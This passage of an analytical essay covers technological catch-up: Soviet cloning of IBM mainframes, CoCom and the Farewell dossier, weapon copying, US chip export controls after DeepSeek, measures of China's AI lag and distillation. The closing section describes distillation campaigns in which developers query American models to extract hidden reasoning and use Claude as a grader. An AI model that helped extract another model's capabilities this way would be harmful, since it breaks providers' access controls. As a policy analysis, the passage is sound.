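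The software was much easier to copy. Programmers took IBM's operating system apart, changed some of it and adapted it for Russian-speaking users, but much of the code remained IBM's.

Production of ES computers began in 1972, seven years after IBM's first deliveries, and more than three of those years passed before the treaty. RCA, an American company working from the same public manuals, announced largely compatible machines before the end of 1964 and was delivering them by 1966. Lack of information about the design can therefore explain little of the Soviet delay. The late decision, the need to coordinate several countries and a weak electronics industry are more likely causes.

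By 1972 IBM had moved on to the System/370. Equivalent ES models appeared in the late 1970s, so the lag between comparable models stayed at roughly seven years. Estimates of the overall gap are larger. Gus Weiss, an economist who worked on technology policy in several American administrations, wrote in *Duping the Soviets* that around 1970 the Soviets trailed the West by more than a decade in computers and microelectronics. He also cites Roald Sagdeev, Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser, who later put the gap at 15 years. The two figures suggest that the gap widened, but both are retrospective, and Weiss does not explain how either was measured.

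### Whether copying kept the Soviet Union behind

Soviet engineers could hardly start copying a model before IBM announced it, and by the time their version was in production, IBM was selling the next one. If a copy takes seven years and the leader brings out a new generation every six, the follower is always more than a generation behind, even if it copies perfectly. Cloning also took money and engineers away from Soviet designs. Programmers who might have written original systems adapted IBM's instead, and the Soviet Union came to depend on IBM's decisions about what a computer should do.

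The Soviet Union did have a respectable design of its own, the BESM-6, which was completed in 1965 and could carry out about a million instructions a second. But Soviet industry made only 355 of them and kept the machine in production for 19 years, until long after Western manufacturers had replaced individual transistors with integrated circuits. An industry that slow to replace its best original design would probably have fallen behind even if it hadn't cloned Western computers.

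Soviet designers continued to develop high-performance computers, notably the Elbrus line, alongside the IBM copies. Yet Weiss, drawing on Sagdeev, reports that the Soviet Union never built a supercomputer of its own, and that its spies did not obtain the design of a Western one. The failure to build one is an imperfect test of what would have happened without cloning, because the designers might have done better with the resources that went into the ES series. But they would still have depended on the same component factories. Weiss describes Soviet managers as bad at turning laboratory results into products, with poor quality control and badly organised plants, and those problems would have hurt any design.

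Copying probably set a minimum for the Soviet lag, and weak manufacturing lengthened it. But copying also helped the ES countries build more than 15,000 compatible mainframes. Several incompatible Soviet lines probably would not have spread as widely or had as much software.

### Export controls

The Soviet Union had more need to copy computers because Western export controls limited what it could buy. From 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated their sales to communist countries through a committee known as CoCom. Its members agreed on a list of products and technical data to withhold, and selling anything above the agreed limits required an exception.

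In the early 1970s President Richard Nixon pursued détente, a policy of easing tension with Moscow partly through trade. In late 1973 he asked for a study of which computers the United States could safely sell to the Soviets, and Weiss led it. Weiss assumed that the Soviets, who were short of foreign currency, would spend what they had on the most powerful machines available. Those were also the most dangerous to sell, because they could help with nuclear weapons calculations and codebreaking. He concluded that the possible sales were small and the risk was large.

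Nixon approved his recommendations in March 1974. The new rules allowed sales of somewhat more powerful computers, but restricted the technology for making them and banned exports of the largest machines. (Today's controls on AI chips also use performance limits.) After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Jimmy Carter tightened the policy by cancelling several computer sales.

The 1974 rules stopped the Soviet Union from getting powerful computers legally, but it could still get them illegally. In 1970 the KGB had set up Directorate T to collect Western science and technology, with an operating arm called Line X. Its officers joined the delegations that visited the United States during détente. On a visit to Boeing, one guest put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Another group, which included leading figures of the Soviet computer industry, got visas to visit a watch company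 on Long Island. Three days before arriving, it asked to see nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm as well, too late for the Defense Department to object.

Weiss and a few colleagues suspected an organised campaign but could not interest the intelligence agencies. Officials replied that there was no evidence of one and that such a campaign was not usual Soviet practice. Nobody had told the agencies to collect such evidence, so the lack of it meant little. The CIA had made a similar mistake when it assumed that atomic espionage had not helped the Soviets build their bomb.

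### The Farewell documents

In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who evaluated what Line X collected, began passing documents to the French, who code-named him Farewell. During an earlier posting in Paris, a French counterintelligence officer had helped him hide an embarrassing incident from Soviet officials (Oleson, *Farewell Dossier*, 2024). In July 1981 President François Mitterrand told Ronald Reagan about him.

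Vetrov supplied about 4,000 documents. The documents identified more than 200 Line X officers in ten KGB stations, contained over 100 leads to people those officers had recruited, and listed the technology Moscow still wanted. Line X had obtained two-thirds to three-quarters of what it had been told to get. Weiss wrote that this made his "worst nightmares" come true, because Soviet military and civilian research seemed to rely largely on Western work.

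The number of stolen documents is a poor measure of how much the Soviet Union could build from them. By Weiss's own figures, the Soviet lag in computers grew while Line X was getting most of what it asked for. Theft may have kept the lag from growing more, and it may have helped more in other fields, such as radar. But Weiss's figures don't support the idea that a rival who gets most of the documents will soon have the products too.

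In January 1982 Weiss suggested to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that American intelligence use the KGB's shopping list to supply Line X with what it was looking for, but with faults that would appear only later. Weiss thought the plan would work even if the Soviets found out, because they would then have reason to distrust everything they had stolen. A follower that distrusts what it has stolen has to test each part or design before using it, and so loses much of the time it saved by stealing.

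The CIA, the Defense Department and the FBI carried out the plan with help from American companies. According to Weiss, altered chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon also planted misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence. Separately, CIA briefings to allied governments led to the expulsion or exposure of about 200 Soviet officers and their sources, and Line X collapsed in Europe.

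Weiss, who had proposed the deception, called it a great success that the Soviets never detected, but he gave no figures for the damage or the delay. It is easier to believe that the expulsions set the Soviets back, because they removed many of the people collecting Western technology.

### The disputed pipeline explosion

The most famous claim about the operation is that it blew up a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. Thomas Reed, a former air force secretary who had worked on Reagan's National Security Council staff, made the claim in a 2004 memoir. He wrote that the CIA let the Soviets steal control software with a hidden fault that later drove the pressure in the pipeline too high. William Safire also credited the sabotage with a "huge explosion in Siberia" in a column that the Taipei Times (2004) carried.

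Weiss mentions turbines on a pipeline but no software or explosion, though he was writing in a CIA journal and may have had to leave things out. Vasily Pchelintsev, who had headed the KGB in the region, denied Reed's story in 2004, though he had reason to deny an American success. He remembered a pipeline explosion in April 1982, but said that bad construction had caused it, that nobody was hurt and that crews had repaired the damage within a day. Thomas Rid, a scholar of cyber conflict, later reviewed the story and found no independent evidence for it. Without such evidence, the explosion should not count as an example of sabotage delaying a rival.

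### Why complex weapons have become harder to copy

More recently, China stole a great deal in trying to match American fighter aircraft and still lagged. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, use this case to challenge the common assumption that latecomers can catch up cheaply by copying. They argue that copying is quicker and cheaper than inventing only if the follower already has most of the skills, laboratories and factories it needs, and the leader's knowledge spreads easily. In their view, the growing complexity of weapons has made both conditions harder to meet.

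A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Each part can interfere with others, so the number of possible faults rises much faster than the number of parts. Tolerances have also tightened. On one stealth aircraft, three screws that stuck out by less than an eighth of an inch made it visible to radar.

Civilian industry is therefore less useful for making weapons than it used to be. During the First World War, car makers could switch to making aircraft and tanks, but modern weapons need specialised tools that few civilian firms own. An American spy ring told the Soviet Union how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to copy them. But a follower can sometimes buy what it lacks. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold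 the Soviets suitable equipment, in breach of CoCom's rules.

Gilli and Gilli also stress tacit knowledge, the lack of which had slowed the Soviet copying of the atomic bomb. The United States itself needed more than ten years and $90 million to remake a material for its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and almost all the experts had left. Such knowledge is also now spread across large organisations. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first stealth attack aircraft, but more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a single defector could explain only a small part of the newer plane.

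They test the argument on two cases. In the earlier one, Germany copied HMS *Dreadnought*, a British battleship that made all existing ones obsolete.

| | *Dreadnought* | F-22 stealth fighter |
|---|---|---|
| Entered service | 1906 | 2005 |
| Follower | Germany | China |
| Follower's earlier experience | Little more than a decade of building warships | Mostly Soviet aircraft designs from the 1950s and 1960s |
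| Access to the leader's technology | Limited, and the navy ignored some of what it had | Some 50 terabytes of stolen data, a crashed F-117 and help from foreign firms |
| Result | Comparable ships within three to five years | The J-20 entered service in 2017 but was still inferior in early 2019 |

Germany succeeded although its naval chief had opposed bigger ships and obstructed research on turbines. It could use Krupp's knowledge of steel to make armour and its strong chemical industry to make propellant. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3 per cent of German shells and 2.45 per cent of British shells hit their targets, according to a count cited by Gilli and Gilli.

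China spent about $22 billion on military aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015, but one intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test, and the aircraft entered service with an older, weaker engine. Small wings near the J-20's nose also made it easier for radar to detect. Gilli and Gilli had little direct evidence about its sensors and software, but inferred that these were behind as well because Chinese media had reported problems with the simpler flight-control software.

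The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. Gilli and Gilli count China's 20 years of failing to catch up from the start of its project in the late 1990s, before the F-22 was in service, but they count Germany's three to five years from the appearance of *Dreadnought*. If both are counted from the leader's entry into service, China's lag was at least 14 years in 2019, still about three times Germany's or more. They also put the J-20's cost advantage at 14 to 20 per cent, but the prices they quote, $100–120 million against $143 million, imply 16 to 30 per cent. Their evidence ends in early 2019, and China has since built the J-20 in large numbers with Chinese engines, so the aircraft's faults then are a poor guide to its quality now.

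The political scientist Robert Farley accepted that much of the argument holds for the most advanced weapons but questioned how well it applies to others. In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), he pointed out that many weapons whose spread worries governments are much easier to master. Many industrialised countries could build cruise or ballistic missiles, and whether they do seems to depend more on norms than on difficulty. A state may also decline to copy a weapon it doesn't need, so slow spread alone does not prove that copying is hard.

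Gilli and Gilli replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that the growth in complexity matters more than differences between types of innovation. In the second part, they added that a single-engine fighter cannot tolerate even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure, so a nearly perfect copy may not be good enough. They had criticised Michael Horowitz for writing that specific technologies are easy to copy, and he also joined the debate in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019).

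Farley's objection limits the claim but does not refute it. Two cases are too few to establish a trend across all weapons, but they show that large-scale theft does not always produce an equally capable aircraft within a decade.

### What carries over to software

Gilli and Gilli consider software one of the hardest parts of a modern fighter to copy. Taking the aircraft apart does not reveal how its programs work, and the programs have to fit its hardware exactly. The F-35 has 5.6 million lines of code, and even a small error can be fatal. These difficulties apply to a follower that has to write its own version, but one that has the program and a compatible computer can run it as is, as the Soviets did with IBM's operating system.

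An AI model's weights are even easier to use in this way. Gilli and Gilli quote the former American defence secretary Ashton Carter and his coauthors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". But much of the skill that goes into training a model ends up in its weights, which can be stolen. The chips needed to run the model are among the hardest products to copy, however, so the argument about precise manufacturing applies to the hardware.

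The argument about tacit and organisational knowledge applies mainly to a rival that wants to keep up with the leader. Stealing a model's weights does not give the rival the knowledge to train the next model, just as copying IBM's code did not give Soviet factories the knowledge to make better circuits. If the leader keeps improving, a rival that relies on theft has to steal again.

Most software also tolerates imperfection much better than a fighter engine does. A model slightly worse than the best can still write useful programs or translate documents, so a follower can benefit long before it catches up. Gilli and Gilli's standard, equal performance against the most advanced opponent, would therefore overstate how long a leader's commercial advantage lasts. The standard fits military uses better, because a country that obtains a frontier model still has to connect it to its own sensors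 and weapons and test the combination, with difficulties like those China had with the J-20.

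## Chip export controls and the DeepSeek release, 2022–2026

The chips that train and run AI models are much harder to copy than the models. In October 2022 the United States stopped selling the best ones to China, partly to slow Chinese AI. A little over two years later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to OpenAI's best, and people have argued ever since about whether the controls failed.

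### Why the United States restricted chips

By 2022 Chinese developers could collect their own training data, read about most of the leading methods in published papers, and hire from a large pool of trained engineers, but they could not make the best chips. The American company Nvidia designed those chips, and TSMC made them in Taiwan with machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build. A few governments could therefore cut off the supply.

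*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) set out the aim of the chip export controls three weeks before they were issued. Sullivan said the United States had followed a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. He added that that year's sanctions on Russia had shown that export controls could also wear down an adversary's military.

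The older policy set a target for the size of the lead. If the aim is instead the largest possible lead, no estimate of China's lag can show that the controls are tight enough. Sullivan was talking about chips, and a long lead in chips does not necessarily produce an equally long lead in AI models.

How much a shortage of chips lengthens the lag depends on how quickly training gets cheaper. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given performance in language models halved about every eight months, nearly a threefold fall each year. Suppose a follower can spend only 1/k as much compute on a training run as the leader, and the compute required falls by a factor of g each year. The follower can then afford to match the leader's result after

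T = ln k ÷ ln g

years. If g is 3, a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute waits about a year and a half, and one with a tenth waits about two years. Halving the follower's compute adds between seven and eight months, however much it had before. The formula assumes that the follower learns of each improvement as soon as the leader does and does not copy the leader's model.

A country with half as many chips can run roughly half as many copies of a model. Chip controls should therefore be more reliable at limiting how widely a rival can use AI than at delaying its first success.

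The 2022 rules covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia soon designed the H800, a version of its best chip with slower connections, and sold it to China legally. Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules* describes how the United States tightened the rules a year later to cover such chips and restricted sales to Chinese companies' overseas branches. Nvidia then made the H20, which had far less processing power but fast memory, so it was poor for training models but good for running them.

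### What officials and executives believed

The first rows of the table below report what executives and officials said in interviews, essays and speeches. The last three come from CAISI (2026), Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* and Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the American government, and the Mint piece is a Wall Street Journal article.

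| Date | Who | Estimate of China's lag |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Joe Tsai, chairman of Alibaba | Possibly two years |
| May 2024 | Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google | Two or three years |
| January 2025 | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | DeepSeek was close to American models seven to ten months older |
| March 2025 | Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI | About three months in some core technologies |
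| June 2025 | David Sacks, White House adviser on AI | Perhaps three to six months |
| January 2026 | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | "A matter of months" |
| May 2026 | CAISI | About eight months |
| July 2026 | Ryan Fedasiuk, American Enterprise Institute | Less than the usual estimate of six to eight months |
| November 2026 | Researchers in both countries, according to the Wall Street Journal | Roughly six months |

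Estimates of China's lag behind the United States fell from years to months between the spring of 2024 and early 2025. The actual lag probably shrank too, but not by that much in under a year, so the early estimates were most likely too long. Schmidt revised his view before DeepSeek's release, saying in December 2024 that he used to think the United States was a couple of years ahead, but that China had caught up remarkably in the previous six months.

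Few of these people explained how they had estimated the lag, and several had a stake in the answer. Amodei was arguing for stricter chip controls, and Sacks was warning against regulation that might hold American companies back. They also meant different things by the lag, as forecasters of the Soviet bomb had. Lee was talking about particular technologies, Amodei about one company's model, and CAISI about an average over many tests.

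### DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a long series of steps before it answers. This made it much better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI did not publish the method and hid most of the steps from users. DeepSeek, a company that grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou, released its own reasoning model, R1, just over four months later, on 20 January 2025.

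The interval between OpenAI's and DeepSeek's releases depends on which models one compares. DeepSeek had shown a preview of its reasoning model in November, ten weeks after OpenAI's preview. By DeepSeek's own tests, R1 matched the full version of o1, which had come out less than seven weeks earlier. These intervals are measured from OpenAI's public releases, and OpenAI must have had working versions before then.

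DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. DeepSeek started from V3, an ordinary language model it had released in December. It gave the model problems whose answers a computer could check, had it attempt each one several times, and adjusted it towards the attempts that scored above the group's average. The model learned to write longer chains of reasoning largely on its own. The method was fairly simple, and DeepSeek already knew from OpenAI's release that a similar method would work. OpenAI also alleged that DeepSeek had distilled its models.

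On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's market value fell by nearly $600 billion as investors sold its shares. Many had read that DeepSeek trained its model for less than $6 million, while American companies were planning to spend tens of billions on data centres.

That figure, $5.576 million, comes from DeepSeek's report on V3, not R1. DeepSeek multiplied the 2.788 million hours of H800 time it used by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said in the report that this covered only the official training of V3 and left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for a little under two months, and buying that many would probably have cost tens of millions of dollars. In a version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek put the additional cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000.

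SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek's total spending on servers was about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek has not confirmed this. Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained about a year earlier, cost a few tens of millions of dollars. On a comparable basis, DeepSeek's run was several times cheaper, not hundreds of times. A year of general progress would be expected to account for some of that saving.

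The published cost is still useful for estimating replication time. DeepSeek had just published most of its recipe, and the cost is roughly what a company would pay to repeat the successful run if it already had the recipe, the data and access to the chips.

### Whether the controls failed

Critics of the controls point out that DeepSeek came close to the frontier within months while using the H800, a chip that Nvidia had deliberately weakened. The shortage may have made DeepSeek's engineers more inventive. To cope with the H800's slow connections, they set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that the controls strengthen Chinese competitors. In an interview described in Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma*, he called American policy a mistake that would be "hard to unwind". Huang has a financial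 interest in opposing the controls, which lost Nvidia a large market, but China's drive to build its own chips gives his argument some support.

Defenders of the controls reply that R1 was not a proper test of them. DeepSeek trained its model on H800 chips, which the first version of the rules allowed until October 2023, and chips bought before a ban keep working for years. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem had been the embargo on advanced chips, never money.

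They can also point to the company's trouble serving customers. In February 2025 DeepSeek stopped letting developers add credit to their accounts because it did not have enough servers. Reasoning models make such shortages worse because they use extra compute to reason through each question.

Almost any result is consistent with the argument that the controls have not taken effect yet, unless its supporters specify when the effect should appear. If chips bought before the ban explained R1, the lag behind US models should have grown as those chips aged. It does not seem to have grown by 2026, when CAISI estimated it at eight months, close to Amodei's estimate in January 2025.

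But China still had access to new foreign chips during those years. Mint reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that Chinese companies got 24 per cent of their AI computing power by renting it remotely from data centres abroad, and 22 per cent from smuggled chips. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including its co-founder, over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. An estimate of China's computing power based on legal chip sales would therefore have been too low, much as the CIA's estimates of Soviet uranium were.

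The controls as the United States enforced them clearly did not keep China years behind. They may have added some months to its lag and reduced the number of people its companies could serve, but nobody can measure what the lag would have been without them.

### How researchers measure the lag

CAISI borrows a method from school examinations, treating AI models as students and test problems as exam questions. It gives each model a capability θ and each problem a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the problem is

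p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI finds the capability values that best fit the results and converts them into points, with 400 points corresponding to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a problem. It then looks for the date when the best American model first matched the Chinese one's capability. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, V4 Pro got 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given problem were about 14 times as high. V4 Pro was roughly level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

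This average combines very different results.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 99% | 96% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

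A test that both models have nearly solved can't show much of a gap between them, so the choice of tests has a large effect on the estimate. On the tests that DeepSeek itself reported, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier, which would put it two months behind instead of eight.

Such differences arise partly because developers can tune a model to well-known tests, deliberately or by training on material that contains the questions. They can also choose which results to publish. CAISI tries to avoid both problems by including unpublished questions and choosing its tests before it sees the results. However, it is part of the Commerce Department, which has a political interest in the outcome. When CAISI published its first comparison in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*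 that "American AI dominates". CAISI has also published findings that favour DeepSeek. In 2026 it found V4 cheaper to use than the closest American model on five of seven tests, although it had found DeepSeek's earlier models more expensive than a comparable American one.

Epoch AI measures how long the best open-weight models take to match the best models of any kind on an index that combines many tests. It put the average at about three months in 2025 and four in 2026. The average includes American models such as Meta's Llama, so it is not a direct measure of China's lag, though it is often treated as one because most of the leading open-weight models are now Chinese. Epoch's separate comparison of the two countries found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Epoch's index relies largely on public tests, which developers can tune their models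 to more easily than CAISI's private ones.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures the gap on cyber tasks, such as breaking into a simulated network. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. This estimate is more useful than a general average to a government worried about hacking, but it doesn't measure the gap in scientific research or business use.

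These measures gave very different impressions of Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six- to 12-month American lead, and that this lead might have disappeared. K3 had beaten the newest American models in one ranking of website programming. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) tallied Moonshot's published results on 35 tests. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. Fedasiuk's report was titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

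A week after the release, the British and American institutes published their own results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested whether K3 and the best American models could exploit 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The American models achieved the most serious kind of attack, running code of their own choosing, in 20 cases on average, while K3 never did. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

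The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, so the comparison shows what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. They also based K3's overall cyber score on a single set of tests. K3 may well have been very close to the frontier in website design and many months behind in hacking, in which case no single number describes how far behind it was.

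All these comparisons exclude unreleased models. If American companies withhold their best systems for several months, a rival that matches the best public model is further behind than it appears. A Chinese company could also withhold a model, but it has less reason to if it wants to win customers from better-known competitors.

The gap in capability that a lag in months represents depends on how fast the leader is improving, so the gap can grow while the lag stays the same. If American models start improving twice as quickly and the Chinese lag stays at seven months, the difference in capability doubles.

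Matching a test score requires only one working copy of a model. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so at one byte each, it would take about 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips just to hold the model in memory. One copy can answer many users at once, but a company with hundreds of millions of users would need a great many copies.

### From the H20 to the H200

The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales. By then Chinese regulators were discouraging Chinese firms from buying the H20 and had summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's alleged security risks, which the company denied.

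In December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip. The H200 was roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). This policy was close to the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected.

The Commerce Department published the rule in January 2026. It would consider each licence application individually instead of presuming refusal. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: sales to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia sold to American customers, buyers had to pass checks, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The government also collected a 25 per cent tariff.

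Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry. Selling H200s helps Chinese developers match American models sooner, but it may also take customers away from Chinese chipmakers and so delay China in matching American chips. Refusing to sell has the opposite effects. Officials who disagree about exports may therefore have different worries, some about China copying models and others about it copying chips.

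The Chinese government was in no hurry to accept the chips. By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). But Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) reported that month that Nvidia had not yet delivered any of the H200s it was cleared to sell to ten Chinese companies. The buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. Chinese officials reportedly feared that someone could tamper with the chips, which had to pass through the United States so that the US government could collect its share of the sales.

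In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China let in the first deliveries, for ByteDance and Tencent, in August. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland, and Chinese chips had already taken over much of the market.

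Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales under these licences in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Reuters reported that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Sales of $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price of an H200, so the two figures probably do not describe the same shipments. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, but did not explain why.

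Beijing's reluctance to rely on American chips is easier to understand as a response to a commitment problem. The United States banned the H20, allowed it, then allowed a better chip, and could not credibly promise to keep selling. If China built its AI industry on American chips, it would give the United States a way to stop that industry later. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, made a similar complaint in *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. He said that Washington eases its controls for a while and then revokes the licences.

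China's alternative is to buy chips from its own companies, especially Huawei. Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's, and Chinese factories have to make them without ASML's most advanced machines. By limiting imports, Beijing accepts slower progress in AI now to guarantee Chinese chipmakers enough customers to improve. Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst, told the Global Times that the H20s and H200s already in China could support companies' current operations for another six to 12 months. He expected more trouble training the next generation of models, because that requires thousands of chips to work together reliably for months.

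### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia or Singapore without importing any. The Biden administration wrote a rule in January 2025 that would have required licences for chip exports worldwide, but in May 2025 the Trump administration decided not to enforce it.

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, has been under American investigation for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China. It denies wrongdoing.

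On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop companies from getting around the chip controls by renting computing power. According to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, the rule requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Foreign data centres also need a licence to rent large amounts of restricted computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres that already do this have until February 2027 to get a licence or drop the customers. The rule exempts chips used for social media and other commercial purposes. This exemption will be hard to police because companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance develop advanced models alongside their ordinary business.

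Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that week that no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips were needed, but many in Congress disagreed. Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China* describes several bills that gained support after the scandal, including one to restrict remote access and others that would let Congress block sales the administration had approved. Another bill would require chips to report their location.

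Lawmakers were also questioning how the administration had handled the H200. On 2 December Nvidia's top lawyer told four of them that the Commerce Department had shown Nvidia its proposed conditions early in the year. Nvidia then asked Alibaba and ByteDance for comments and passed their position to the government, according to a committee summary in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). It is unclear whether the department changed anything as a result. Reuters had already reported that a Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s in October despite being on an American blacklist.

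The Wall Street Journal expected the new rule to widen the American lead. If China lost all its rented and smuggled computing power at once, it would keep 54 per cent of its present total. By the earlier formula, with training costs falling by a factor of three each year, that loss would add about seven months to China's lag. The true effect will probably be smaller. The United States had only eight export-control officers abroad in 2025, though it planned to have 20 by the end of 2026, and some data-centre owners may find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China than to look for new customers. Chinese companies can also protect their training runs by cutting other uses of computing power, in which case their users would notice the shortage well before it showed up in tests of their best models.

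## Distillation campaigns against American models, 2024–2026

Export controls limit the chips Chinese developers can use, but the developers can still query American models and train their own models on the answers. In 2025 and 2026 American companies, and later the American government, accused Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that a US official told Reuters Washington considers this practice the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. If so, American developers could widen the gap again by cutting off access, but this would achieve little if Chinese developers depend mostly on their own engineering.

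### How distillation passes on capability

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. In the original method, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), a small "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities of a larger "teacher". Applied to text, the training reduces this quantity at each step:

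−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match.

An outside customer normally sees only the teacher model's text, so the follower has to train the student model on the one token the teacher produced at each step. That token carries much less information than the teacher's full set of probabilities for that step, so the follower needs more answers.

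A student model learns far more from worked solutions than from final answers. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens on one problem, and these can show the student when to try another approach or check a result. American developers hide most of this reasoning from customers, and the campaigns they complain about tried to extract it.

A follower can also use the teacher model to grade answers. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) says DeepSeek had Anthropic's model Claude score answers against a grading guide. DeepSeek could then reward its own model for attempts that scored well. A student trained this way can in principle become better than its teacher, because it is not imitating the teacher's answers.

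Distillation doesn't supply the chips to train or run a model. It also works well only if the student model is already good. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training weaker open models on ChatGPT's answers. People rated the models' answers about as highly as ChatGPT's, but the models had mostly picked up its style and had hardly improved on tests of skills that the copied answers didn't cover.

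Distillation also doesn't show a follower how the teacher model's developers found their methods. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who trained a Chinese model on answers from OpenAI's o1, warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. But a follower can use a frontier model for research and engineering as well as for training data. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Alibaba also used Claude to build its training infrastructure and to work on new model designs.

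### The accusations

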